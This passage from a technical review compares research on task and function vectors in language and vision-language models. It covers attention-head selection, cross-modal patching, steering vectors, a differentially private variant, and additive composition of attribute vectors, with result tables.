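Instructions and examples mostly selected different heads, however. Of the 20 heads selected by each, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and post-trained versions. These overlaps are small but well above chance. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 heads on average in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, and about 0.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. The selected heads changed little with the length of the instruction or the kind of uninformative text, so these choices are unlikely to explain the difference.

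In the four Llama models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, the top 20 heads for examples also had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the effect of the top 20 for instructions. The researchers conclude that the models spread their processing of instructions over more heads.

### Mixing heads and vectors

Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs on the other. All the mixed vectors performed worse than the ordinary ones, but in most cases the loss was smaller when the heads were selected with instructions and the outputs came from examples than in the reverse case. Control tests showed that an arbitrary set of heads wouldn't have worked. Heads with almost no effect gave no improvement, and heads with negative effects often made accuracy worse than using no vector at all.

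They interpret the asymmetry as evidence that instructions use heads with a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. The effects of the individual heads give only partial support for this. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, replacing one head's output raised the probability of the correct answer by these amounts on average:

| Heads selected with | Tested on examples | Tested on instructions |
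|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

In absolute terms, instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts (0.0037) than example heads have on instruction prompts (0.0019). As a share of the best heads' effect on the same kind of prompt, however, the values are 25% and 28%. In the other three models, example heads clearly lead on this relative measure, at 33% to 50% compared with 16% to 23% for instruction heads. The asymmetry therefore depends on the measure, but the two sets of heads overlap little either way.

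Adding the instruction and example function vectors together usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, it sometimes worked about as well as adding both. This happened less often when they chose the best layer for each model or tested the vectors on the type of prompt they weren't extracted from. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from combining different information, but they don't determine how much.

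Luo and colleagues average two vectors, and the average is never longer than the longer of the two. Their 18% gain therefore can't come from doubling the strength of the intervention, though it can still come from reducing noise.

### Do the findings conflict?

Luo and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples lead to similar task vectors, while Davidson and colleagues conclude that the function vectors from the two do not form a common representation. These results are compatible because task vectors and function vectors are different things. A task vector is a whole hidden state, to which all the heads up to that layer contribute. If one head adds (1, 0) when the model reads examples and another adds (1, 0) when it reads an instruction, the hidden states are the same even though the two prompts used different heads.

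Davidson and colleagues note that they didn't test the kind of task vector that Hendel and colleagues introduced, and that failing to find a common representation does not prove that none exists. Their models also process only text, and their 50 tasks include just two of Luo and colleagues' six, capitals and currencies.

The evidence that instruction vectors are similar to example vectors is also limited. In the 2024 maps, the instruction and example vectors for most tasks cluster together in later layers and share some decoded tokens. But Luo and colleagues don't report the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector, so there is no figure to compare with the 0.58 they found for mismatched task vectors.

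Two kinds of representation can also exist side by side in one model. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four text-only models. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice examples. A relation's function vector from open-ended examples was nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice examples. The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. These heads were in similar layers to the heads used to build function vectors, but the top five of each kind did not overlap in any model.

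Opiełka and colleagues call the summed outputs of these other heads concept vectors, and found that their effects differed from those of function vectors. In one prompt, the model saw examples of both antonyms and French translations, then had to respond to the word "salty". An antonym function vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because brackets were part of the multiple-choice format. The concept vector from the same examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. This supports Luo and colleagues' suggestion that example vectors carry information about the answer format. But concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples, as in Luo and colleagues' main experiments.

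Opiełka and colleagues compared formats of examples, not instructions, so their result applies to instructions only by analogy. A whole hidden state contains the outputs of both groups of attention heads, so the heads that make hidden states similar across specifications may not be the ones that make patching work.

The closest evidence on how text-only models represent instructions in whole hidden states comes from Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They gave OLMo-2 models an instruction followed by a query, and saved the hidden state of the last instruction token. When they patched this state into a filler token before a query that had no instruction, the model ranked the correct answer higher. The model had therefore summarised the instruction before processing the query, much as Idefics2 does when it receives the instruction alone.

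Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. In a task about whether an animal can fly, for example, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked much better than patching either alone. Luo and colleagues patch only one layer, so their accuracies may understate how much task information the model extracts from an instruction. Methods that test one attention head at a time have the same problem, because a head that works only in combination with others would score low. Davidson and colleagues' lists could therefore be missing some heads that instructions and examples both use.

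A direct test would apply both methods to the same VLM. Researchers could identify the most important heads in Idefics2 separately for instructions, text examples and image examples, then remove the heads that matter only for examples. If the instruction vector stayed the same and the example vector lost its effect, instructions and examples would depend on different heads even where their hidden states are similar.

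## What the vision-language model inherits from its language model

LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna and Idefics2 on Mistral, two language models that originally processed only text. Luo and colleagues found that further training with images changed little about how these models represent tasks. When the corresponding VLM processes an image, a task vector that Vicuna or Mistral computed from text examples works about as well as one of the VLM's own.

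### The same examples in two models

Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to the language model and the VLM, saved the delimiter's hidden state in each, and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Then they ran the VLM on an image query and patched in the language model's vector.

This test only makes sense for a VLM and the language model it started from. The numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning, and two models that start from different random weights usually encode the same information differently. A vector from Vicuna could be almost at right angles to one from Mistral even if both models represented the task equally well. Idefics2 started from Mistral's weights, so it could keep Mistral's encoding.

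The average similarity between matching task vectors is 0.95 for Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Mistral and Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched task vectors. Luo and colleagues explain in the 2024 version of the paper that the 0.58 comes from Idefics2 alone. Mismatched vectors in LLaVA-1.5 could be more similar than that, which would make its 0.95 less remarkable.

Mismatched vectors share a lot, since each comes from a colon in the same template, where the model is about to give a short answer. To estimate how much this raises the similarity, suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part m and a task-specific part d, at right angles to m. If the task-specific parts all have the same length and are also at right angles to one another, the similarity of two mismatched vectors is

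|m|² / (|m|² + |d|²)

This equals 0.58 when the shared part accounts for 58% of the squared length. For two vectors whose task-specific parts have a similarity of c, the total is

0.58 + 0.42c

A total of 0.89 then gives c ≈ 0.74. So the task-specific part of the vector would be clearly similar in Mistral and Idefics2, but less similar than the vector as a whole. This estimate is rough because training with images may also have changed the shared part, in which case c would be higher.

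### Accuracy with the language model's vector

The table shows accuracy on image queries when the task vector comes from the VLM itself or from its original language model.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, own vector | LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna's vector | Idefics2, own vector | Idefics2, Mistral's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-Capital | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Country-Currency | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
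| Animal-Latin | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Animal-Young | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Food-Color | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Food-Flavor | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The language model's vectors have a slightly higher average score in both VLMs, but the advantage comes from a few tasks. In LLaVA-1.5, nearly all of it comes from Animal-Young and Food-Flavor. On these two tasks, LLaVA's own vectors only match the score from always giving the most common answer, while Vicuna's vectors exceed it by about 15 points. In Idefics2, the advantage comes entirely from the currency task. Without that task, Mistral's vectors average 0.50 and Idefics2's own vectors average 0.53. The results support the claim that the language model's vectors work about as well as the VLM's own, but are weak evidence that the language model's vectors work better.

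If the advantage in LLaVA-1.5 is real, training with images may have weakened the model's ability to learn from text examples. Luo and colleagues don't test this. Comparing Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 on text queries, with the same examples in the prompt, would show whether Vicuna also learns these two tasks better without images.

### Applying a text-only function to an image

Vicuna's vector for capitals makes LLaVA-1.5 give the right capital for a third of the flags, even though Vicuna has never processed an image of a flag and its vector can't depend on what flags look like. The natural interpretation is that LLaVA recognises the country from the image, the vector supplies the relation "capital of", and the later layers retrieve the city much as they would for a country's name. Accuracy depends little on whether the vector comes from Vicuna or LLaVA, but it is much lower for flags than for country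 names.

However, LLaVA's later layers were no longer the same as Vicuna's when tested, and may have learned to apply textual tasks to images during the VLM's training. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, avoided this problem by freezing the language model. They connected it to DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without captions or labels, and trained only the projector.

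The training questions had the form "Is there a crow in this image?" and covered 1,216 specific kinds of object. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers left out all questions about 53 broader categories, such as birds and tools, then tested the model on these categories with new images. The model had to combine what the projector had learned about crows with the language model's knowledge that a crow is a bird.

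With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the VLM scored 78.4 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight. Always giving the more common answer scored 39.2, and random guessing would score about 50. Xu and colleagues also tested smaller models after replacing their pretrained weights with random ones. These models learned the specific objects but did little better than chance on the broader categories, so the category knowledge must have come from the text-only training.

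Xu and colleagues tested whether the projector turns a picture of a crow into something like the word "crow", to which the language model then applies a rule about crows. They trained new projectors on deliberately wrong labels. When they swapped labels within a category, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins, the score with Qwen3-8B was 79.8, about the same as before. When they swapped labels across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, the score fell to 50.0, no better than guessing.

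So for the language model to apply the rule to pictures labeled "crow", the pictures also need to resemble one another. In the experiments with correct labels, the VLMs did better on categories whose pictures the encoder represented more similarly. How well the language model had learned a category from text had no detectable effect, though all the tested models had learned the categories fairly well.

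It is less clear whether any group of similar pictures would work. Xu and colleagues also swapped labels between whole categories, for example giving bird names to pictures of vegetables. On the same small dataset, the model scored 51.5 with the swapped labels and 57.5 with the correct ones. The difference was not significant, which they took as support for the idea that visual similarity matters. But 51.5 is also close to random guessing, so the experiment can't show that knowledge about birds carried over to the vegetables.

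These results complicate the natural interpretation of the flag example. A VLM might recognise a flag well enough to answer "France" and still represent it in a way that doesn't let the later layers retrieve "Paris". This could partly explain why the same vector works much better on names than on flags. Xu and colleagues' evidence covers only categories, though, and their model answered explicit questions instead of inferring a task from examples. They also tried spatial relations such as "above" and "below", but their models failed to learn even the relations included in training.

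### Steering with vectors from the language model

If a VLM keeps its language model's representations, other kinds of vector should carry over too. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took vectors for concepts such as spatial relations and counting from the text-only models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and used them in PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3, the VLMs built on those models.

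Their most effective method starts from a small set of sentences with one marked word each, such as a number word for counting. The vector for the concept is

v = (average hidden state of the marked words) − (average hidden state of other words in the same sentences)

The researchers then add the vector to the VLM's hidden states at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the vector. They chose α and the layer using separate questions, and added the vector to the image tokens, the text tokens or both. They never changed the token from which the model produces its answer, which is the one Luo and colleagues patch.

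On questions about spatial relations, this method at best raised accuracy from 76.0% to 83.3% in the smaller PaliGemma 2, from 79.3% to 83.3% in the larger one, and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. The gains in counting were at most 2.7 points. For comparison, Gan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 prompts for each concept and kept the best, which changed accuracy by at most 2 points, up or down. Each concept had only 150 test questions, so a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers.

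On five other datasets, steering raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. Idefics3's accuracy on CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple computer-generated scenes, rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without this result, the average gain from steering is 5.7 points. Gan and colleagues point out that Idefics3 did better before steering on Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the same test, than on CLEVR. Its low starting score on CLEVR therefore looks suspicious, and steering may have fixed a problem with the form of the model's answers instead of improving its counting.

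A gain also doesn't always mean that a textual vector changed how the model represents the image. In the smaller PaliGemma 2, the vector for spatial relations worked best when Gan and colleagues added it only to the text tokens, where it may simply have emphasised the question. Adding it only to the image tokens gave a gain of 2.7 points.

A small experiment with colours gives more direct evidence. Gan and colleagues gave the larger PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" from Gemma 2 to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the most probable colour changed first to orange and then to red. The model seems to have combined the colour from the text with the one in the image, since a vector that only made the word "red" more likely would not obviously produce orange first.

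### Early fusion as a test of inheritance

Mantis-Fuyu, the early-fusion model, also applies task vectors from text examples to images. Luo and colleagues write that its underlying model, Fuyu, learned to process text and images together from scratch. If so, a model can develop a shared representation without having vision attached to a finished language model.

This argument depends on how Adept trained Fuyu. If Adept started from the weights of a text-only model, Mantis-Fuyu would be another possible case of inheritance. Even in a model trained from scratch, text could come first in a looser sense. The model might learn a task such as naming capitals mainly from text, then learn to connect images to it later in the same training run.

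Researchers could test this by saving copies of an early-fusion model throughout training. If text vectors worked on text queries long before image vectors worked on anything, and the image vectors then became similar to them, the task representation would probably have originated in text. If both appeared together and were similar from the start, text would have no special role.

### Proposed reasons for a shared representation

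Luo and colleagues write that they have no definitive explanation for why VLMs share task representations. They mention several hypotheses from other research, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

Language and perception may have a similar structure. People describe orange as close to red because the two look alike, so a model could learn something about the arrangement of colours from text alone. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 common colour terms. For each pair of terms, they compared the similarity of a language model's vectors with the distance between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look to people.

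Abdou and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In sentences that differed only in the colour term, the best layer of the text-only model BERT reached 0.24. BERT and CIELAB therefore agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was statistically significant and disappeared when the colours were shuffled. But it was far from complete, and Abdou and colleagues consider a perfect match unlikely because people use colour words for much more than describing what they see. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.23, so a large model isn't necessary to pick up this structure.

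Xu and colleagues describe related work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick from 2022, who gave GPT-3 text descriptions of worlds with rotated compass directions. Given some of the new directions, the model could work out others, such as south. Rotation preserves the relations between the directions, just as swapping labels among birds preserves the category of birds. Xu and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their own because swapping crows with kayaks breaks up the category.

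A similar structure in image and text representations would make it easier for a projector to connect images to a language model. This similarity helps explain how the model recognizes a flag, but it explains less well how the model names the country's capital. The appearance of the French flag doesn't resemble the relation between France and Paris, so the task must come from somewhere else.

Larger models may also become more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models of different modalities converge on similar representations because they all model the same world. Abdou and colleagues' results fit this idea to some extent. The best agreement with CIELAB rises from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.16 in the base version and 0.24 in the large one. There is no comparable evidence for task vectors, since all three VLMs in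 Luo and colleagues' experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The Platonic hypothesis also concerns separately trained models. Two such models could arrange colours in the same shape but in different directions, and a researcher would need to rotate one space to match the other. Cross-modal patching works without rotation, so the text and image vectors must already lie in similar directions within the same model.

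Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps different kinds of input into one space in its middle layers, processes them there, and converts the result into the required form in its last layers. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central region of the brain combines information from vision, hearing and other senses.

Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states for 1,000 photographs and their captions in LLaVA and in Chameleon, an early-fusion model. In both, a photograph was more similar to its own caption than to the captions of other photographs. Neither model was trained directly to produce this similarity, but LLaVA's captioning stage could have encouraged it by fitting image features to an existing language model. Chameleon had no such stage, so it provides better evidence that joint training can produce a shared space by itself.

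Wu and colleagues also tested whether Chameleon uses this space. They gave it images with two colours, replaced the hidden states of one colour's patches with the output vector for the name of a third colour, and asked about the colours in the image. If the inserted vector only made the model more likely to say the third colour's name, it would also affect the answer about the unchanged colour. They report that such interventions reliably lead to the intended answers, although this experiment covered only 48 combinations of four colours.

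These experiments concern the content of an image, such as its colours or the scene in its caption. They don't show that a model represents a task the same way whether it infers the task from pictures or from words. The hub hypothesis also describes the shared space better than it explains how that space arises. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can use structure that different kinds of data share, while Luo and colleagues mention a possible bias towards learning one simple function for all specifications of a task. Either idea could apply to both early and late fusion.

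Text does not need to dominate a shared representation space. Wu and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a text-only model whose training data was relatively balanced between languages. Sentences and their translations had similar hidden states in its middle layers, but the logit lens mostly decoded these states to symbols without a clear meaning, whereas in Llama 2 it gave English words. So when a task vector from images decodes to "headquarters" in Idefics2, the English word may reflect the language that dominated training. A VLM with more balanced training could share task vectors between text and images even if those vectors didn't decode to a readable word for the task.

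## Task vectors built from attention heads, and adding vectors together

Luo and colleagues represent a whole task with one hidden state at one layer. That is often enough for a model to name a country's capital from its flag, but many questions about images are harder to reduce to one vector, because each query has its own question as well as its own image. Several groups have therefore built task vectors for VLMs from the outputs of individual attention heads. Others have added task vectors together to combine tasks. The examples in these studies always include images, so the results show that VLMs form task vectors but don't test whether text and image examples produce the same vectors.

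### Why one hidden state may not be enough

Patching erases any information about the query already in the last token's representation. This matters little when the query is a flag, but it matters more when the query is a photograph of a tin with the question "What flavour is this soup?" By the middle of the network, the representation may already combine the question with part of the image, and the remaining layers would have to combine them again after the patch.

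Replacing the outputs of selected attention heads is less destructive, because the other heads still bring in information from the image and the question. The replacement can also act in many layers, whereas a vector inserted at layer 16 has no effect on earlier layers.

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) compared several of these methods in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*. On the 18 text tasks of Hendel and colleagues, a single hidden state averaged 75.8% accuracy across five text-only models, compared with 90.8% with 15 examples in the prompt. SITE, which edits attention heads in every layer, reached 91.0%, but it also learns some of its settings from labelled answers, so the heads may not be the only reason for its higher accuracy. Function vectors, which come from heads but are added at a single layer, reached only 48.2%. On visual questions and image classification in Idefics2, a single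 hidden state from examples hardly improved on using no examples.

### Multimodal Task Vectors

Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, wanted VLMs to learn from hundreds of examples, more than a prompt can hold. Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens per image and accepts 8,192 tokens, so even without any text its prompt has room for only 32 images. Their method spreads the examples over many runs:

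1. Run the model T times, each time on N examples and a query, and average every head's output at the last token.
2. Use separate labelled queries to choose the heads whose outputs to replace.
3. For each new query, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages and let the model answer.

The average for head l is

μ(l) = (1/T) · [z(l, 1) + … + z(l, T)]

where z(l, t) is the head's output at the last token in run t. With 32 layers of 32 heads and 128 numbers per head, the averages contain up to 131,072 numbers, compared with 4,096 in one hidden state. In the main tests on visual questions, Huang and colleagues used 100 runs of four examples each, plus another 100 examples to choose the heads.

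To choose the heads, they adapted REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes choices more likely if they led to good results. Each head has an adjustable probability of being selected. For every labelled query, the algorithm draws 32 random sets of heads, inserts the averages into each set, and measures how well the model predicts the first token of the correct answer. It then adjusts the probabilities, but not the model's weights, to favour the sets that did well. The labelled queries have the same format as the later test, so they contain no examples if the test prompts contain none.

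The table shows accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge.

| Model | VizWiz, no examples | VizWiz, 8 in prompt | VizWiz, inserted averages | OK-VQA, no examples | OK-VQA, 8 in prompt | OK-VQA, inserted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 35.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
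| Idefics2 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5 | 28.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Mantis-LLaMA3 | 36.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Inserting the averages beat putting eight examples in the prompt every time, but on OK-VQA the lead is below one point in three of the four models. VizWiz uses the answer "unanswerable" for questions that can't be answered from the photograph. Huang and colleagues told the models about this answer in every prompt, but the models can learn how often it is correct only from examples, so some of the large gains on VizWiz may come from learning when to give it.

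They also tested the method on choosing between two species of flower or bird, with one labelled image of each in the prompt. Qwen-VL was only slightly better than guessing, and inserting the averages raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds. The other three models already scored 83% to 89% and gained 1 to 6 points. The examples used to compute the averages included none of the test species, so the vector must carry information about the kind of task, such as how to compare the query with the two labelled images.

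One result from Huang and colleagues suggests that their method doesn't always need the large number of examples they emphasise. In VILA-1.5, averages from a single run with four examples scored 57.4 on VizWiz and 40.0 on OK-VQA, about as much as averages from 400 examples. Putting four examples in the prompt scored only 39.3 and 35.6. Most of the improvement in this model must therefore come from how the method uses the examples, including its use of labelled answers to search for heads.

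More examples did help Qwen-VL. Its VizWiz score rose to 56.4 when each of the 100 runs contained 25 examples. With 25 examples placed in the prompt instead, it scored 49.8, more than the 45.6 in the table.

On VizWiz, Qwen-VL scored 36.4 with function vectors and 37.0 with the method of Hojel and colleagues, barely above the 35.2 without examples. Neither comparison is very strong, because Huang and colleagues inserted the function vector at a fixed layer without searching for a better one, and gave the other method only ten runs with one example each. Fine-tuning on VizWiz scored highest, at 62.0, but reduced accuracy on OK-VQA from 58.6 to 25.1.

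Heads chosen for one task can partly be reused for another, at least when both involve questions about photographs. When Huang and colleagues used VizWiz to select heads in VILA-1.5 and filled them with averages from OK-VQA, the model scored 38.3 on OK-VQA, compared with 40.6 when the heads were selected for OK-VQA. A successor, *Where and What Matters* (2025), selects both the locations and what to insert at each one.

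The visual examples and queries in these experiments all combine an image with text. The results show that such examples produce a reusable task vector in a VLM. The experiments don't test whether text-only examples would produce similar averages or lead the search to the same heads.

### A private version, and what the noise implies

Averages over sensitive images, such as medical scans, can reveal information about individual patients. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) adds differential privacy to Huang and colleagues' method to prevent this. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1, one record can change the probability by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance δ for exceptions.

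For visual questions, they split 900 examples into 100 non-overlapping groups. In each group's run, they shrink the combined head outputs of every layer to a length of at most 1. They then average these outputs over the groups and add random noise to the averages once. After that, the model can answer any number of queries without weakening the privacy guarantee.

With ε = 1 and heads chosen on public data, Qwen-VL scored 50.4% on VizWiz, compared with 54.6% without the privacy measures and about 35% without examples. The method works less well where the original vectors help little. On TextVQA, which has questions about text in images, inserting Qwen-VL's averages reduced accuracy by 4.5 points even without noise. In Idefics2, the private version failed on both sets of medical questions.

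The amount of noise is relevant to how much the averages matter. One group can change them by at most √32 / 100 ≈ 0.057, since there are 32 layers and 100 groups. With δ = 0.00001, the standard formula for the noise added to each number gives

σ = 0.057 · √(2 · ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε ≈ 0.27

A layer has 4,096 such numbers, so the noise has a length of about 0.27 · √4096 ≈ 17. The averages have a length of at most 1. Ngong and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula, but the noise is still more than ten times as long as the averages.

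Later layers could still detect the task despite the noise, because the noise is spread over 4,096 directions and its typical size in the direction of the averages is only about 0.27. But the search for heads is run with the noisy averages already inserted, so it might find heads where suppressing the normal output helps, whatever replaces it. On the flower task, Qwen-VL scored 96.2% with the private method and 76.8% without it. Ngong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weak performance of the original method, and suggest that limiting extreme values and adding noise can also make the method more robust. Inserting pure noise into the same heads would show how much the averages contribute.

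Their study assumes that these vectors exist in VLMs and examines whether they can be private. It doesn't compare text examples with image examples.

### Function vectors for relations in images

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) extended the function vectors of Todd and colleagues to relations between objects, such as "above" or "holding". They used two small VLMs, OpenFlamingo-4B and the more recent Qwen3-VL-4B. Each example contains an image, the name of one object, and the name of a second object that stands in the relation to the first. If the relation is "above" and the query gives an image and the word "cup", the model must name the object above the cup.

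They tested four directions in artificial images, then seven spatial relations and five actions in photographs from GQA, a dataset with labelled objects and relations. They selected the heads with the method of Todd and colleagues, but corrupted the prompts by giving four examples that each showed a different relation. For each relation, they built the vector from the ten strongest heads. Accuracy was highest with about 6 to 12 heads and declined when they included more.

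The models learned little from examples in the prompt, especially on the artificial images, where four examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 19.5% to 26.8% and OpenFlamingo's from 4.8% to 9.7%. Accuracy rose more on the five actions, from 39.9% to 57.7% for Qwen3-VL and from 21.8% to 41.1% for OpenFlamingo.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the function vectors on 1,000 labelled images in the artificial setting, keeping the model fixed. The next table shows accuracy on artificial images of ten objects that had not appeared before.

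| Method | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples in the prompt | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Extracted function vector | 11% | 23.3% |
| Fine-tuned function vector | 13.6% | 72.2% |

Each image contains five objects besides the one in the query, so naming one of them at random would be right 20% of the time. The extracted vector in Qwen3-VL does hardly better. The model reaches 72.2% with the trained vector, so it can determine the relation when it receives a suitable vector. But that vector comes from training on correct answers, so it may not resemble anything the model forms from examples.

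The same four directions served to build vectors for diagonal relations, such as "above and to the right". Fu and colleagues took one example of the diagonal relation and measured how probable each direction's vector made the correct answer. These probabilities, divided by their sum, became the weights:

v = w(above)·v(above) + w(below)·v(below) + w(left)·v(left) + w(right)·v(right)

For example, if the four vectors gave the correct object probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, the weights would be about 0.43, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.43. When the combined vector was applied to a new image, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1%, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt, and OpenFlamingo reached 16.8%, compared with 8.1%. The base vectors were probably the fine-tuned ones, since the extracted ones perform so poorly. For objects that are above and to the right, the model might also find many of them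 with the vector for "above" alone, so comparing the combination with its best component would be a stricter test than comparing it with prompting.

The vectors for the four directions are also more distinct in Qwen3-VL than in OpenFlamingo, which fits Qwen3-VL's better performance. Their cosine similarities range from −0.02 to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL and from 0.90 to 0.96 in OpenFlamingo, where the vectors are almost the same. The study provides evidence that relations between objects, such as "above", can have task vectors in a VLM, but the researchers extract every vector from examples with images and none from text alone.

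### Classifying with twenty heads

*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Sparse Attention Vectors, which reads the outputs of individual attention heads without changing them. For a task with fixed answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the method averages each head's output separately for each answer, using about 20 examples per answer. A head classifies a new input by choosing the answer whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the head's output. The 20 heads that classify the examples most accurately then vote on new inputs.

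These heads make up less than 5% of the total, but their vote is often much more accurate than the model's own answers. In the VLM LLaVA-OneVision, it raised accuracy from 31.4% to 94.3% on VLGuard, a test of recognising harmful content, and from 83.2% to 99.6% on flowers. Inserting averages by the method of Huang and colleagues had almost no effect, giving 32.9% and 83.2%. The vote didn't improve Qwen2-VL's VizWiz score of 68.3%.

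The model originally scored 31.4% on VLGuard, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so something prevented it from giving the right label even though a few heads distinguished the two classes well. A researcher can read an input's class from those few heads, but this doesn't show that they cause the model to perform a task, because Mitra and colleagues bypass the model's output. A head may also separate harmful from harmless images regardless of the task in the prompt. The study is therefore only indirect evidence of task vectors in VLMs, and it doesn't test whether text and image examples share a task representation.

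### Adding the vectors of two attributes

In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) returned to whole hidden states and asked whether the vector for judging two attributes of an object, such as colour and material, is roughly the sum of the vectors for each attribute. They used five attributes in CLEVR's artificial scenes and three in GQA's photographs. Their sample prompts pair an image with a word or phrase, such as "cube" or "red cube", and the answer is yes or no.

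To extract a vector, they gave the model three examples and a fixed dummy query, and saved the hidden state of the last text token. For colour and material, the sum is

θ(sum) = θ(colour) + θ(material)

In a new query without examples, they add this sum to the hidden state h of the last token at the same layer:

h′ = h + θ(sum)

For comparison, they extract θ(direct) from examples that involve both attributes and add it to the hidden state, giving h′ = h + θ(direct). Luo and colleagues replace the hidden state instead.

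A small example with invented numbers shows what this addition does. Suppose the first entry of a vector is common to all the tasks, and the others stand for colour, material, size and position:

θ(colour) = (2, 1, 0, 0, 0)

θ(material) = (2, 0, 1, 0, 0)

θ(sum) = (4, 1, 1, 0, 0)

If the direct vector is (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), the sum has the right attributes but twice the common part. With h = (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), the model continues from (6, 1, 1, 0, 0) after adding the sum and from (4, 1, 1, 0, 0) after adding the direct vector. The cosine similarity between the sum and the direct vector is 10 / √(18 · 6) ≈ 0.96. But the sum for size and position, (4, 0, 0, 1, 1), has a similarity of 0.77 to the direct vector, entirely because of the common part.

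The measured similarities follow this pattern. In IDEFICS-8B (probably Idefics2, judging by its size), the correct sum has a similarity of 0.74 to 0.83 with the direct vector across layers 17 to 24, while a random sum of two attribute vectors has a similarity of 0.62 to 0.71. Much of the similarity therefore doesn't depend on which attributes are summed.

Accuracy distinguishes the sums more clearly. The table shows the results for IDEFICS-8B on CLEVR, as averages over three random seeds with standard deviations.

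| Attributes | Examples in prompt | Direct vector | Sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, material | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Colour, size | 0.76 ± 0.27 | 0.85 ± 0.12 | 0.63 ± 0.24 | 0.44 ± 0.05 |
| Shape, colour | 0.83 ± 0.26 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.34 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |
| Shape, position | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.39 | 0.67 ± 0.16 | 0.39 ± 0.07 |
| Size, position | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.56 ± 0.32 | 0.37 ± 0.05 |
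| Shape, material | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Shape, size | 0.68 ± 0.18 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.07 |
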